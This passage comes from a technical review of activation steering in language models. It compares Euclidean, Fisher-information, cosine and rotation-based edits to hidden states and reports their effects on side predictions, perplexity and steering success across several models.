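The Euclidean edit to the boundary nearly triples the probability of "friend", a word unrelated to the change from male to female. Dual steering prevents this by also lowering the second entry of h. In this example, the side effect of the Euclidean edit is largest at the boundary and disappears at the mirror image. A longer edit can therefore have a smaller side effect than a shorter one, contrary to what the quadratic law for small edits would suggest.

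Park and colleagues follow the curved path in small steps. At each step, they recompute M as the covariance of the output vectors under the current predictions, known as the Fisher information, and apply the general formula. If the model assigns probability only to "father" and "uncle", M contains no information about the direction towards "mother", and the step is undefined. They therefore add 0.005 times the identity matrix to M, which mixes in a little Euclidean distance.

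They tested dual steering on Gemma-3-4B, using more than 300 word pairs for changes such as a verb to its third-person form or English to French, and on MetaCLIP-2, which matches captions to images. They compared it with Euclidean steering when both gave the target concept the same probability, using three measures: the total probability of the word pairs, the KL divergence of everything except the concept, and changes in the ranking of outputs. Dual steering generally did better on all three. For example, when they steered the caption "a photo of one cat" towards "dog", Euclidean steering ranked a picture of a cat and a dog first partway through, while dual steering moved probability directly from cat pictures to dog pictures.

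Euclidean steering did better along the difference of mean hidden states. For several concepts, it kept the total probability of the pairs nearly constant and so changed little else, although the ranking of other outputs could still shift. The condition on the probe also failed in practice, since dual-steered states usually gave the concept a lower probability than real states with the same probe score. Reaching a target probe confidence therefore does not guarantee the intended output, even when the edit minimises KL divergence.

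Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* that the Fisher information at the last layer measures the variance of the changes in the logits, weighted by the model's predictions. For a small edit, the KL divergence is about half this variance. The quadratic law for steering strength has the same form. They also prove that the divergence is at most a constant times the squared Euclidean length of the edit. A short edit therefore limits the damage at this layer, but a long one need not be harmful. For example, an edit that raises every logit equally doesn't change the predictions.

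#### Extending the method to earlier layers

Most steering takes place before the last layer. There, Wang and colleagues use the Jacobian J to approximate how an edit changes the final state. Each entry of J is the rate at which one entry of the final state changes with one entry of h. If H is the Fisher information at the last layer, the matrix for the earlier layer is M = JᵀHJ. They also use J to translate a probe at the last layer into a direction at the earlier one.

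They tested this on three changes of verb form in GPT-2 Small, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. The table gives each alternative's KL divergence on the unrelated predictions, divided by their method's, at equal concept change. A value above 1 means their method changed the unrelated predictions less.

| Alternative | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same method with Euclidean distance | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |
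| Difference of means | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| Best alternative for each case | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |

These figures are medians, and the difference of means still did less damage in about 30 per cent of cases on each model. The first row is the best evidence on distance, because only the matrix M differs. It shows a moderate advantage for changes to single words. The figures for the two larger models leave out the deepest layer tested. On those models the method also needs a few hundred partial runs of the network for each edit, while the difference of means needs only an addition.

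### Cosine instead of Euclidean distance

Laguna and colleagues tested how the choice of distance affects their objective, which balances the probe's loss against the distance moved. They replaced Euclidean distance with cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the old and new states and ignores their length. On the synthetic data and the animal photographs (the AwA2 dataset), networks without extra training responded visibly less to interventions under cosine distance than under Euclidean distance. On AwA2, giving these networks correct concept values under cosine distance even lowered their AUROC slightly. AUROC measures how well a network ranks the right class above the wrong ones. Networks fine-tuned for interventions responded equally well under both distances.

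Laguna and colleagues conclude that the distance should suit the network's space of hidden states. Differences in edit strength may also have affected their comparison. Cosine distance never exceeds 2, whereas Euclidean distance has no upper limit, so the same λ weights the probe's loss differently under each. If they used the same λ for both, cosine distance's weaker results may partly reflect a value of λ that suited it poorly.

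### Rotating the state without changing its length

Adding a vector usually changes the length of h as well as its direction. Vu and Nguyen (2025) and You and colleagues (2026) proposed rotating the state instead, on the view that its direction encodes the concept and that keeping its length protects the text. Let d be the steering direction with length one, and e the unit vector along the part of h perpendicular to d. A rotation to a target cosine c is

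h′ = β‖h‖ (c d + √(1 − c²) e), with β = 1

If distance is measured by angle, the smallest edit that gives the hidden state a cosine of c with the concept direction d is to rotate it towards d. Adding a very long vector can overwhelm the information from the prompt, but rotation does this only as c approaches 1. At c = 0.7, the component perpendicular to d still has 0.71 of the hidden state's length.

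*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* uses measurements on eight models to support keeping the hidden state's length fixed. From the fourth layer onwards, the standard deviation of the lengths was at most 15 per cent of their mean. But the models were processing answers to TruthfulQA questions, and lengths can vary much more elsewhere. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) found an average variation of 53 per cent in Gemma-2-9B across ten collections of text.

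Aparin and Gaintseva separated the effects of angle and length in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They steered the models towards truthfulness, positive sentiment (on two datasets) and non-toxic language. In each comparison, all six methods used the same difference-of-means direction, at a layer three quarters of the way through the network.

They first tested whether the models encode these concepts in a state's direction or its length. They trained one probe on the full states, one on states rescaled to length one, and one on the length alone. Across the 28 combinations of model and dataset, rescaling never changed the accuracy by more than 0.9 percentage points. The length alone gave accuracies of 45 to 58 per cent, close to chance, even for Gemma, where lengths varied most. This is strong evidence that, for these concepts, length carries almost no information a linear probe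 can use.

It doesn't follow that an edit should preserve the length. To test this, Aparin and Gaintseva held the angle fixed and changed β. The table compares rotations that keep the length with rotations that increase it by 20 per cent. Perplexity is relative to the unedited model, and the change in success is in percentage points, averaged over models and datasets.

| Target cosine | Perplexity, same length | Perplexity, 20% longer | Change in success, same length | Change in success, 20% longer |
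|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | +1.6 | +0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | +6.0 | +6.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | +6.7 | +7.3 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | +3.5 | +4.8 |

Length had little effect on success, but at large angles a longer state gave much lower perplexity. The same pattern appeared when rotation was compared with adding just enough of d to reach the same cosine. If h starts perpendicular to d, reaching a cosine of 0.7 by addition makes the state 40 per cent longer. At large angles, addition usually gave lower perplexity and better MMLU scores than rotation.

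In practice, adjusting the length helps less than one might expect from these ratios, and choosing a moderate angle matters much more. At a cosine of 0.7, perplexity was still more than 80 times its normal value with the longer state, and success was lower than at 0.3. At 0.3, success was already close to its maximum, and length made almost no difference.

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer state has more capacity for information other than the concept. Another possible explanation is that greater length limits how much the later layers amplify the disturbance. Transformers rescale the state before each main computation, so the next layer receives the same input from two states that differ only in length. But the layer adds its output to the state as it was before rescaling, so the output changes the direction of a longer state less. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these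 explanations.

Keeping the length fixed did not reliably keep the text fluent in other comparisons either. In the detoxification tests of *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, the rotation from You et al. raised the perplexity of Qwen2.5-7B's output from 22 to 68, while adding the difference of means raised it only to 28. On Falcon-7B, perplexity was 22 with the rotation and 76 with the addition, though the addition also removed more toxicity.

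Aparin and Gaintseva also tested whether the smallest rotation is better than a larger one that reaches the same cosine. They kept the length and the cosine fixed but turned the perpendicular part of the state by an extra 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees. Perplexity rose by 22 to 23 per cent on average, which supports leaving everything except the concept direction unchanged. The increase was 32 to 43 per cent when they turned it towards directions in which the states vary a lot, compared with 15 to 21 per cent for random directions. Each range comes from only two combinations of model and dataset, but the results are evidence against using Mahalanobis distance to measure damage, since it gives less weight to moves in high-variance directions.
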